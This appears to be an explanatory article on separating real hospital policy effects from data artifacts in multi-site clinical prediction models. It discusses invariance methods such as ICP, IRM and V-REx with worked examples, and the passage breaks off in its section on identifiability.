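# Telling real site effects from artifacts when models are trained across hospitals

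## What differs between hospitals, and which differences should a prediction reflect?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results or a chest X-ray, to estimate something the clinician does not yet know, like whether the patient has pneumonia or will survive the next thirty days. Developers often train these models on records from several hospitals, partly to get more patients and partly in the hope that varied data will help the model work elsewhere. But the same laboratory value can go with a high risk of death in one hospital and a low risk in another. The reason may be that one hospital treats those patients better, or it may be a scanner, a charting habit, or the kind of patient who ends up in the database. A model meant for a new hospital has to handle these cases differently, but the records don't identify the cause.

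An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, here usually one hospital or one hospital database. If X is a patient's features and Y is the outcome, each environment e has its own joint distribution P_e(X, Y). The ordinary way to train a model, empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all n patients and picks the function f with the smallest average error, (1/n) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i). The formula has no term for where a patient came from, so the model uses any feature that lowers the average error, regardless of why it does. Domain generalization is harder because a model trained on several environments must work in a new one whose data it has not seen.

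### Causal graphs and three kinds of shift

Much of the work on this problem uses causal graphs, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from one node to another when the first directly influences the second. A variable's mechanism is the process that generates it from its direct causes. An unobserved confounder is an unrecorded variable that influences both a feature and the outcome. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) gives an example from sleep apnea research. Prediction performance differed between sleep-clinic patients and people from the general population who matched them on measured characteristics, because nobody had measured everything that leads a doctor to refer someone to a sleep clinic.

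When a model is applied to a new population, it matters whether its predictors are causes or consequences of the disease. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, compare two ways of predicting Alzheimer's disease. The gene variant APOE ε4 is a cause of the disease. If the new population carries the variant more often, that alone gives no reason to think a carrier's risk has changed, and a model built on the variant remains the best candidate. A high level of tau protein in the spinal fluid is a consequence of the disease. If high tau is more common in the new population, the chance of disease given high tau has probably changed too, even when the biology linking disease to tau is identical in both populations. Both examples assume no confounding, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

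Machine-learning researchers classify such changes by which distribution changes. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same, as when there are more carriers but the risk per carrier is the same. Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same, as when disease is more common but tau levels within the sick and healthy groups are unchanged. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. Wan and colleagues don't require anything to stay the same in their definitions, because several shifts often occur together in practice. Under either set of definitions, the type of shift doesn't identify its cause. A new treatment protocol and a new blood analyzer can both produce concept shift, and Wan and colleagues point out that the observed data may not reveal a difference in underlying biology, so recognizing one takes clinical knowledge.

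### Four kinds of difference

The most familiar cause of differences between hospitals is patient mix. Wan and colleagues cite a model for deep vein thrombosis that was built on secondary-care patients. It missed more cases and raised more false alarms among primary-care patients, who are less likely to have the condition. Patient mix changes how often an outcome occurs at a site, but it doesn't make any individual patient fare better or worse.

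A policy effect is a real change in a patient's outcome caused by the hospital's own actions. For example, if one hospital sends every asthmatic with pneumonia straight to intensive care and another does not, the same person might survive at the first and die at the second. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, warns against treating all variation between sites as a nuisance. Care pathways, resources and therapies can alter the course of a disease, so a model that ignores them may lose clinically meaningful signal.

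Hospitals also differ in who gets which test, at what hour, and in what the staff write down. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) mention research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses, though the patients may not have become any more depressed. Mistakes matter too. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) checked a naive analysis of pneumonia records against a gold standard and found that errors in a minority of cases substantially shifted the apparent mortality.

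Equipment is the last of the four. A spiral CT scanner and a conventional one give different pictures of the same lung.

Differences in charting and equipment are normally artifacts because they change the data but not patients' outcomes. Differences in which patients a database includes, as opposed to which patients the hospital serves, are also normally artifacts. The distinction is not always clear, because a hospital that tests earlier may also treat earlier, which makes its testing practice partly a treatment policy.

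### Pneumonia on X-rays from three hospital systems

Patient mix, charting and equipment can be hard to separate in real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assembled 158,323 chest X-rays, with 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

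| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The bottom row is odd because a model that scores 0.733 at one hospital and 0.805 at the other scores 0.931 on the two together. The pooled score is higher mostly because an image's hospital helps predict its label, not because the model detects pneumonia much better. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

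Another network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH and 99.98% of Mount Sinai test images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but removing them would not have helped much, because on average about 36 of 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%.

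To isolate the role of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and set the pneumonia rates themselves. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 positive images, so the confidence intervals for its two AUCs overlap, and the drop there is much less certain than the gap between pooled and external performance. In the natural data, pooling did no visible harm in Indiana, where the model trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUC, but the extra accuracy that came from recognizing the hospital did not carry over.

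If prevalence were the only difference between the hospitals, a prediction should reflect the gap between Mount Sinai's 34.2% and NIH's 1.2%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia given an image equal the hospital's baseline odds multiplied by how many times as common such an image is with pneumonia as without it. For an image that is ten times as common with pneumonia, the probability is about 11% at NIH's rate and about 84% at Mount Sinai's, and each is right for its own hospital.

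Zech and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap in prevalence. The first is a real difference in patients, since most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The second is a difference in labeling. The program that labeled Mount Sinai's images counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other sites. Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed, so a model that learns the gap learns an unknown mixture of illness and labeling.

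### The hour of a blood test

Records without images contain similar traces. Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients seen over one year at two large Boston hospitals and asked how well 272 types of laboratory test predicted whether a patient was alive three years later. For each type of test, they picked one result per patient at random. Every model included age, sex and race. One version added the test result and whether it was abnormal. Another added only the hour and day of the week when the clinician ordered the test and, for patients with an earlier test of the same type, the time since that test.

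The timing of a test predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests (68%) where either one helped. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived three years, compared with 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. The 4 am patients did worse despite their normal results because doctors generally see only sick patients at that hour. Separating inpatients from everyone else explained only part of the pattern.

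Agniel and colleagues state that the hour of a test does not affect the patient's health, but they reasonably object to calling it noise. A test at 4 am reflects the judgment of a clinician who examined the patient and was worried, and that judgment often appears nowhere else in the record. However, how well the hour reflects that judgment depends on local routine. In a hospital that drew routine blood from every inpatient at 4 am, the hour would be a much poorer guide to who was in danger. Agniel and colleagues concede that a model built on such variables might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. They analyzed the two together, so the study does not measure how well the pattern transfers from one to the other. Their models are also deliberately simple. The 68% figure comes from comparing timing with a single test result, and timing might add far less to a model that already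 contained diagnoses, drugs and the rest of the chart.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Asthma is a harder case than a token on an X-ray or the hour of a blood test because, unlike them, it affects the patient. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods tested produced readable rules, including one that said pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was really in the data. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went directly to the intensive care unit (ICU), and according to the paper, the care there was so effective that it lowered their risk to below the average.

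Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the networks had surely found it too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned.

Caruana and colleagues then fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 10.86% had died. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It again scored asthma as protective, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with those conditions also received early and aggressive care. Because the model adds up a separate score for each feature, an expert can delete or redraw the asthma score.

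In a causal graph, one path runs from asthma directly to death and raises the risk, while another runs through intensive care and lowers it. The records show the two effects combined. That combined effect is the right one for predicting what will happen to asthmatics who get the usual care, but it is dangerous for deciding whether to send an asthmatic home, because going home removes the protection of intensive care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) described the same model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Testing on held-out patients will not expose the error, since those patients also received intensive care and the model gains accuracy by predicting its benefit.

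The relation would probably also fail to hold at a hospital that did not rush asthmatics to the ICU. This conclusion comes only from the graph, because the case study treats the patients as one group and does not report how many asthmatics went to intensive care or how much it helped them. Hospital policy may not fully explain the relation, either. In earlier slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which would protect them whatever the hospital did.

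### Three meanings of "spurious"

Researchers tend to call misleading relations like these "spurious", but they use the word in different ways. Some mean that the relation is not causal. Vallée, for instance, applies the word to features that predict the outcome in the training data but have no causal or physiological connection to the condition. Others mean that the relation is not stable. Wan and colleagues use the word for correlations that exist in the training data but are missing in test data or real use.

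The third meaning, that the relation is not wanted for the decision at hand, usually goes unstated. Zech and colleagues give the example of NIH images of pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse), which often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that relies on chest tubes might do well at many hospitals but miss pneumothorax in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

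The three meanings give different results when applied to the cases above. Some entries in the middle column are judgments, because none of these studies compared the relation across many hospitals.

| Feature and what it predicts | Does it influence the outcome? | Is the relation the same at every hospital? | Is it wanted for the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal token on an X-ray; pneumonia | No | No | No |
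| Chest tube; pneumothorax | It treats it, but does not cause it | Probably, where treatment is alike | Not for a first diagnosis |
| Hour of a white-cell count; survival | No | Doubtful | Perhaps, at the hospitals that supplied the data |
| Asthma; death from pneumonia | Yes, partly through treatment | Only where care is alike | Yes for an insurer's forecast, no for sending patients home |
| Tau protein; Alzheimer's disease | No, it is a consequence | Not if prevalence differs | Yes, with a correction for prevalence |

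The differences a prediction should reflect therefore depend on where and why someone uses it. If a hospital supplied training data and will not change its care, a forecast there should reflect both patient mix and policy effects. Even an artifact can help while the recording practice behind it lasts. At a new hospital, the forecast should reflect a policy effect only if that hospital follows the same policy. A prediction that guides a treatment decision must exclude the benefit of that treatment, even if every hospital provides the treatment.

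Work on invariance mostly uses the second meaning. From here on, a spurious feature is one whose relation to the outcome changes between environments, and an invariant relation is one that is the same in every environment considered. The metal token is therefore spurious, and so is asthma wherever hospitals treat asthmatics differently, even though the first reflects an artifact and the second at least partly reflects a policy effect. ERM would use both. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for relations that hold in all the training environments, should drop both if it works as intended. Methods that let the modeler declare which mechanisms may change can keep one and discard the other. A chest tube that has the same relation to the outcome at every hospital would pass a test of stability.

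## How do invariance methods decide what to keep?

Invariance methods use several definitions of what it means for a relation to stay the same, but they share a starting point. Suppose the records contain every direct cause of the outcome Y, and call that set of features S*. Hospitals may differ in how common each cause is, and in almost everything else. As long as the causes produce the outcome through the same process everywhere, two patients with the same values of those causes face the same risk at any hospital. In symbols, P(Y | X_S*) is the same in every environment. Consequences of the outcome often lack this property, as with tau protein and Alzheimer's disease. Invariance methods work backwards from this property, looking for features whose relation to the outcome is the same at all the training hospitals, in the hope that it will also be the same at a new one.

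### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this reasoning into a procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It has three steps:

1. List every subset S of the features, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test the hypothesis that the distribution of Y given X_S is the same at every hospital. The test has a significance level α, such as 5%, which is the largest acceptable chance of rejecting a true hypothesis.
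3. Discard the subsets that fail, and output only the features that appear in every subset that passed.

In a linear model, the test can be simple. The analyst fits one regression of Y on X_S to all the patients and computes the residuals, meaning the actual outcomes minus the predicted ones. If the residuals at one hospital have a different average or spread from those elsewhere, S fails the test. For the empty set, the test only compares the distribution of the outcome itself across hospitals. The analyst has to know which hospital each patient came from, but not how the hospitals differ.

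The third step keeps only the features common to all passing subsets, because some of those subsets may contain features that are not causes. Call the resulting set Ŝ. The true set S* fails its test with probability at most α, and whenever it passes, Ŝ must lie inside it. So P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α, which means the chance of naming even one false cause is at most α. The guarantee doesn't cover missed causes, so an empty output always satisfies it. With a single hospital the output is nearly always empty, because there is no second hospital whose data could make the empty set fail its test.

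Simulations by Peters and colleagues show this trade-off. Across 100 simulated settings, ICP selected a false cause in no more than about 5% of data sets, while the error rates of competing methods reached 40% and higher. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which infers the direction of causation from the shape of the noise.

The linear test can also reject the true causes if their effect on the outcome is curved. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) therefore uses a more general condition, which is that the outcome must be independent of the hospital label given the features X_S. Among patients with the same values of those features, knowing the hospital should not improve a prediction of the outcome.

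Many clinical outcomes, such as death, are yes or no. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) adapted the test to such outcomes in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from X_S and a second model that predicts the environment from the same features, then check whether the two models' prediction errors are correlated. If they are, the environment carries information about the outcome that the features miss. Their illustration uses 500 simulated observations from two environments, where X1 is a cause of the outcome and X2 is a consequence. If the environments were hospitals, the second hospital's patients would average one unit lower on X1, and its X2 readings would be 0.8 units higher for the same outcome. The model with both features predicts better, but of the three nonempty subsets, only X1 alone passes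 the test.

Passing the test doesn't establish that a relation is stable, because the test may also fail to reject when there are too few patients to detect a change. Kook and colleagues also note that when one of the features is continuous, no test can both control false rejections and have any useful power without further assumptions. To get this power, their method assumes that a particular kind of regression model describes the outcome given its causes.

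ICP also tests every subset of features, so the computation grows quickly as features are added. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest using an ordinary regression to shorten the list first. That doesn't help much with a chest X-ray, because no single pixel is a cause of anything.

### Severity and a follow-up test

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a small example to show what a method for such data has to do. They give the variables no clinical meaning, but a hospital reading is easy to supply. Let X1 be the patient's severity on admission, Y how far the patient then deteriorates, and X2 the result of a follow-up test that staff order after the deterioration. Such a test would be no use for a forecast on admission, but in records that someone assembles after discharge it can easily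 end up in the same table as the admission data. All three variables are deviations from an average, so they can be negative:

- X1 is random with variance s.
- Y = X1 + noise of variance s.
- X2 = Y + noise of variance 1.

The hospitals differ only in s. Suppose s is 1 at one hospital and 4 at the other, and each hospital fits its own least-squares regression.

| Features in the regression | Coefficients when s = 1 | Coefficients when s = 4 | General formula |
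|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 alone | 0.67 | 0.89 | 2s/(2s + 1) |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1/(s + 1) and s/(s + 1) |

Only the regression on severity (X1) gives the same result at both hospitals. The coefficient on the test result (X2) changes because patients vary more at the second hospital while the test's noise stays the same, so noise makes up a smaller share of the variation in test results there. For the same reason, a regression on both features puts more weight on the test and less on severity at the second hospital.

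Dropping the test increases prediction error at these two hospitals. With X1 alone, the mean squared error is 1 at the first and 4 at the second. With both features and coefficients fitted separately to each hospital, it is 0.5 and 0.8. ERM on equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals gives a model of about 0.29·X1 + 0.71·X2, with errors of 0.59 and 0.84. On held-out patients from the same hospitals, that model looks far better than one based on severity alone.

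A third hospital, with s = 1, runs a different test under the same name, so X2 there has variance 1 and no relation to Y. The pooled model's error at this hospital is 2.02, while the error from using severity alone is still 1. If X1 and X2 can take any value at a new hospital, and Y is still X1 plus noise of limited variance, the pooled model's error has no upper limit. Under the same conditions, the only linear rule with a finite worst-case error is the one that predicts Y from X1 alone with a coefficient of 1.

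ICP cannot find this rule because it requires both the coefficients and the residual variance to be the same across hospitals. The coefficient on severity is the same at both, but the residuals from X1 have variance 1 at the first hospital and 4 at the second, so X1 fails the test. Given enough patients, every other subset fails too, and ICP returns an empty set.

### Invariant risk minimization

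Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, drops that requirement. It also replaces the search over subsets with a search over functions, so it can work with images. The model has two parts. A representation Φ turns a patient's raw features into whatever the model will use, for instance by keeping some features and discarding others. A predictor w turns the representation into a prediction, so the full model is w∘Φ, meaning Φ first and then w. Write R^e(f) for the average loss of a model f at hospital e. IRM then solves:

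minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all predictors w̄, for every training hospital e

The sum is the ordinary training error, added up over hospitals. The new part is the constraint, which requires that if each hospital fits its own best predictor w̄ on top of the same representation Φ, one predictor is best for all of them. If Φ keeps only X1, both hospitals fit a coefficient of 1 and the constraint holds. If Φ passes on both features unchanged, the best coefficients are (0.5, 0.5) at one hospital and (0.2, 0.8) at the other, so no single predictor is best for both.

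With squared error, the best predictor is the average outcome given the representation, so IRM requires E[Y | Φ(X)] to match across hospitals but allows the noise around it to vary. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the average is the probability, which determines the whole distribution. IRM and ICP therefore require the same kind of stability for mortality.

The constrained problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains an optimization of its own. For practical use, Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalized version, IRMv1:

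minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} R^e(w·Φ)‖² ]

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient ∇ is the rate at which hospital e's error would change if w moved slightly away from 1. A gradient of zero means that slightly scaling the predictions up or down would not reduce that hospital's error. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the penalty counts, and at λ = 0 only the training error is left.

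In the example, the pooled ERM model has a gradient of about +0.61 at the hospital with s = 1, where shrinking the predictions would reduce the error, and −0.61 at the hospital with s = 4, where stretching them would. The squared gradients add up to 0.75. The model that uses only severity (X1) has zero gradient at both hospitals, but its summed error is 5, against 1.43 for the pooled model. So λ has to exceed about 4.8 before the severity-only model has a lower total loss, counting both error and penalty. At any finite λ, the best solution still puts some weight on the follow-up test, and that weight shrinks to zero only as λ grows without limit.

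Checking one scaling factor per hospital is also a much weaker requirement than the original constraint. A model that predicts zero for everyone passes, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The training-error term rules that model out here, because its summed error is 10. Arjovsky and colleagues leave open whether other models that are not invariant could do well on both terms, and some do when there are few hospitals.

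The best-known demonstration of IRM uses handwritten digits in artificial colors. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Color agrees with the label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. Color is a little like the metal token on an X-ray, an easy clue whose meaning depends on the source. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 scored 70.8% and 66.9%, and a perfect model that ignored color would score 75%. The difference between 80% and 90% was enough to show that color was an unreliable clue. But the researchers built this dataset to contain the problem that IRM addresses, and on more ordinary image benchmarks IRM and ERM perform about equally well.

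### Equal errors instead of equal rules

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, V-REx. It ignores the prediction rule and compares only how well the model does at each hospital:

minimize over θ: β · Var(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ)) + Σ_e R_e(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, m is the number of hospitals, R_e(θ) is the average loss at hospital e, and Var is the variance of those m losses. The setting β plays the same role as λ in IRMv1. At β = 0 the method is ERM, and a very large β forces the losses to be equal, if necessary by making the model worse at the hospital where it does best.

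A model that relies on a spurious feature will do better at hospitals where that feature is more informative, so unequal errors across hospitals are a sign of this reliance. The paper proves that exactly equal errors lead to the true causal rule under four conditions. The records must include all the direct causes of the outcome, the hospitals may differ only through changes to the features, there must be enough different changes, and the outcome must be equally hard to predict for every patient, even with the best possible prediction.

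The severity example breaks the last condition, and V-REx selects the wrong feature. Predicting from severity (X1) gives errors of 1 and 4 at the two hospitals, while using the follow-up test result as the prediction gives an error of 1 at both. The test result's errors have a smaller sum and no variance, so V-REx selects it over severity at every value of β. The paper states that V-REx performs poorly when the noise in the outcome differs between environments, and that IRM does better there.

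For mortality, the condition almost always fails. If a patient's risk of death is 30% and the model predicts 30%, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For a patient with a 2% risk, it is about 0.02. A hospital with sicker patients will therefore have larger errors even if every predicted risk is correct, and V-REx penalizes a difference that comes only from patient mix.

What each method keeps depends on how the training hospitals differ. The first two rows below change the example so that the noise in the outcome always has variance 1. All three rows assume unlimited patients, λ and β large enough to enforce their penalties fully, and tests that detect every real difference.

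| How the hospitals differ | ICP keeps | IRM keeps | V-REx keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity has variance 1 at one hospital and 4 at the other | X1 | X1 and X2 | X1 and X2 |
| The same two hospitals, plus a third where the follow-up test has noise of variance 4 | X1 | X1 | X1 |
| The original example, in which severity and the noise in the outcome both change | Nothing | X1 | X2 |

In the top row, IRM keeps the follow-up test even though the test is a consequence of the outcome. The two hospitals differ only in the spread of severity, and the joint coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5 at both, so the relation is invariant and including the test halves the error. ICP finds that two subsets pass, X1 alone and X1 with X2, and outputs only X1 because it is in both. When a third hospital with a noisier test is added, the pair fails and all three methods select only severity. *Causality Pursuit from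 Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) makes the general point that the set of invariant features depends on which variables the environments disturb, so a feature can look trustworthy simply because no training hospital happened to handle it differently.

### What happens to a hospital policy

None of these methods takes a description of hospital policy as input. To see how they would handle a difference in policy, suppose in an invented example that severe pneumonia patients have a 30% risk of death on the ward and a 10% risk in intensive care. Mild patients have a 2% risk and always stay on the ward. Hospital A sends 90% of its severe patients to intensive care, and Hospital B sends 20%. This example is enough to distinguish three cases.

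Suppose first that the records show who went to intensive care. Among severe patients, 12% die at A and 26% at B, so severity alone doesn't predict death the same way at both hospitals. But when patients are grouped by both severity and intensive care, each group has the same risk at both hospitals (10%, 30% or 2%). The policy changes who gets intensive care but not its effect. ICP accepts severity and intensive care together as predictors, and IRM can use them too. The resulting model would also be right at a third hospital that sends half its severe patients to intensive care. An invariance method keeps the policy effect here because the records include the variable through which the policy acts.

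This result depends on two conditions that hospital data often don't meet. First, the treatment must be known when the model makes its prediction. A model that runs on admission can't use a transfer that happens the next day. Second, the records must include any reasons for treatment that affect survival. Suppose doctors at A give intensive care to patients who look especially ill in ways the severity score misses, while doctors at B give it to whoever arrives when a bed is free. Then intensive care patients at A are sicker than those at B with the same score, so the risk given severity score and treatment differs between the hospitals. The original version of ICP mostly assumes that there are no unobserved confounders of this kind.

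A policy can also change only what staff test or record after the outcome. Suppose the outcome is now deterioration, which happens to 20% of patients at both hospitals. Staff at A order a follow-up test for 80% of the patients who deteriorate and 10% of the others. Staff at B order it on a schedule, for 60% of patients regardless of condition. A patient with a test on record has a 67% chance of having deteriorated at A and a 20% chance at B. This relation fails every version of the stability requirement, so the methods drop it and keep severity. Dropping it is right for a new hospital whose testing habits are unknown, but a model meant only for A would lose a useful predictor. If both hospitals ordered the test in response to deterioration and at the same rates, the relation would be stable and the model would keep it, even though a third hospital might test on a schedule.

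The hardest case is a policy that changes outcomes but leaves no trace in the records. Without the intensive care column, the pneumonia data show severe patients dying at a rate of 12% at A and 26% at B, with nothing to explain the gap. Severity is a real cause of death, and severe patients do much worse than mild ones at both hospitals, but severity still fails the test because the size of its relation to death differs between them.

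The theory behind these methods excludes hospitals with an unrecorded protocol that saves lives, because such a protocol intervenes on the outcome. Peters and colleagues allow hospitals to differ through changes to any variable except the outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise in the outcome to change, but require the average outcome given its direct causes to be the same everywhere. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, likewise treat causal features as invariant only across environments where nothing has intervened on the outcome itself.

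If someone applies ICP anyway, every subset may fail, leaving an empty output that contains no false causes. Kook and colleagues expect the same result from their version when the environment acts directly on the outcome, provided that no effects cancel out exactly. Alternatively, a wrong subset may pass. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the output will then still contain only direct or indirect causes of the outcome.

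Cancellation is plausible in hospitals, because a hospital with sicker patients may also have better intensive care. Suppose half the patients at A are severe but only 21% at B are. The overall death rate is then about 7% at both. Severity fails the test and the empty set passes, so the only invariant prediction is a 7% risk of dying for every patient. This is correct on average at both hospitals, but it doesn't distinguish mild patients from severe ones. IRMv1 would not necessarily drop severity entirely, because it only penalizes instability and always returns some model. How much of severity that model keeps would depend on λ, and there is no obvious way to choose λ from the data at A and B.

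Peters and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, a weaker test for cases where only a few environments have an unusual outcome mechanism. If the analyst believes that at most two of ten hospitals have such a mechanism, a subset of variables would pass if its relation to the outcome is the same in at least eight of them, and the analyst doesn't need to know which two differ. Anchor regression, a related linear method, is also a partial remedy and dampens site differences without requiring their removal. It may also be possible to require only that a treatment's effect stay the same, since *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) points out that this can hold in every environment even when the baseline risk varies.

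Invariance methods therefore sort relations by stability, not by whether they reflect policy or artifacts. An unrecorded treatment protocol and a miscalibrated severity score can both change the risk at a given score, and a method that detects only the change will drop severity in either case. A policy effect can also be stable. If every training hospital sends asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care works equally well at all of them, the relation between asthma and survival is invariant. All three methods could then keep asthma as a protective feature, and the model would be as dangerous for deciding whom to send home as the one Caruana and colleagues found.

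## Can the data alone tell a real policy effect from an artifact?

Researchers sometimes cannot tell from the records why a relation changes between hospitals, even with unlimited patients and careful analysis, because a treatment that works and a difference in patients or coding can produce exactly the same records.

### Two explanations for the same death rates

In an invented example, hospitals A and B both treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Mortality is 30% at A and 15% at B, and B has a treatment protocol that A lacks. The records show each patient's hospital and whether the patient died, but not how severe the sepsis was.

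Perhaps two thirds of patients at each hospital have severe cases, and the protocol halves mortality in both severe and mild cases. Or perhaps the protocol does nothing, and B has far fewer severe patients.

| | The protocol works | The protocol does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of severe patients at A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Share of severe patients at B | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Mortality at A, severe and mild | 40% and 10% | 40% and 10% |
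| Mortality at B, severe and mild | 20% and 5% | 40% and 10% |
| Overall mortality at A | 30% | 30% |
| Overall mortality at B | 15% | 15% |
| Predicted mortality at a new hospital, C | 15% | 30% |

Which explanation is true makes no difference to a forecast at A or B, but it would matter at a hospital C that adopts B's protocol and has A's mix of patients. Mortality at C would be 15% under the first explanation and 30% under the second. A method that uses only the records from A and B has to give the same forecast for C in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. A compromise of 22.5% is off by 7.5 points either way. More patients would make the estimates of 30% and 15% more precise, but would not show which explanation is true, because both predict those rates at A and B.

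The second explanation can hold even if both hospitals serve the same population. B's staff may also diagnose sepsis in many mild cases that A's staff would record as something else. For every 200 severe patients, A's records might then contain 100 mild ones and B's 1,000. If 80 of the severe patients and 100 of the mild ones die at B, its death rate is 180 out of 1,200, or 15%. That low rate would be an artifact of who gets the diagnosis.

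*Incidence and trends of sepsis in US hospitals* reports a similar pattern between 2009 and 2014. Insurance claims showed sepsis cases rising by 10.3% a year and in-hospital mortality falling by 7.0% a year. When the researchers identified sepsis by clinical criteria instead, the number of cases was stable and mortality fell by only 3.3% a year. Even that smaller improvement is doubtful, because the combined rate of death or discharge to hospice fell by 1.3% a year, which could be due to chance. Coding also differs between hospitals. Chanu Rhee, who led a study of 4.3 million hospitalizations at 193 hospitals, warned that these differences may make it hard to compare hospitals' sepsis outcomes using claims (Healio, *Sepsis surveillance limited by variations in claims data*, 2018).

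### Adding severity to the records

If both hospitals record severity accurately, the two explanations imply different data. Under the first, two thirds of B's patients are severe, and mortality there is 20% for severe cases and 5% for mild ones. Under the second, one sixth are severe, and mortality is 40% for severe cases and 10% for mild ones, the same as at A. An invariance test would reject severity in the first case and accept it in the second.

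Now suppose the protocol has no effect and B's staff use the severe code loosely, giving it to half their patients when only a third of those are truly severe. Mortality among patients with the severe code is then (1/3 × 40%) + (2/3 × 10%) = 20%. The other half are all mild, and 10% of them die. The records would be the same if B's coding were accurate, half its patients were severe, and the protocol halved mortality in severe cases without helping mild ones. Expected mortality at Hospital C is 30% if B's coding is loose and about 17% if the protocol works.

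Poorly coded severity data can still rule out some explanations. If 5% of B's patients coded as mild died, loose coding could not fully explain that rate, because 10% of truly mild patients die. This assumes there are only two levels of severity. If there were a third group of very mild patients, loose coding could again explain the rate.

### Why this is a general problem

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would determine it uniquely. It is not identifiable if two causal models satisfy the assumptions and imply the same data distribution in every environment, but give different values for the quantity. The effect of the protocol is not identifiable, because the two explanations above are two such models.

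Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that pairs like this are typical of hospital records. They ask whether patients in the same true physiological state face the same risk at every hospital. The records contain only a summary of that state, such as a risk flag computed from laboratory results.

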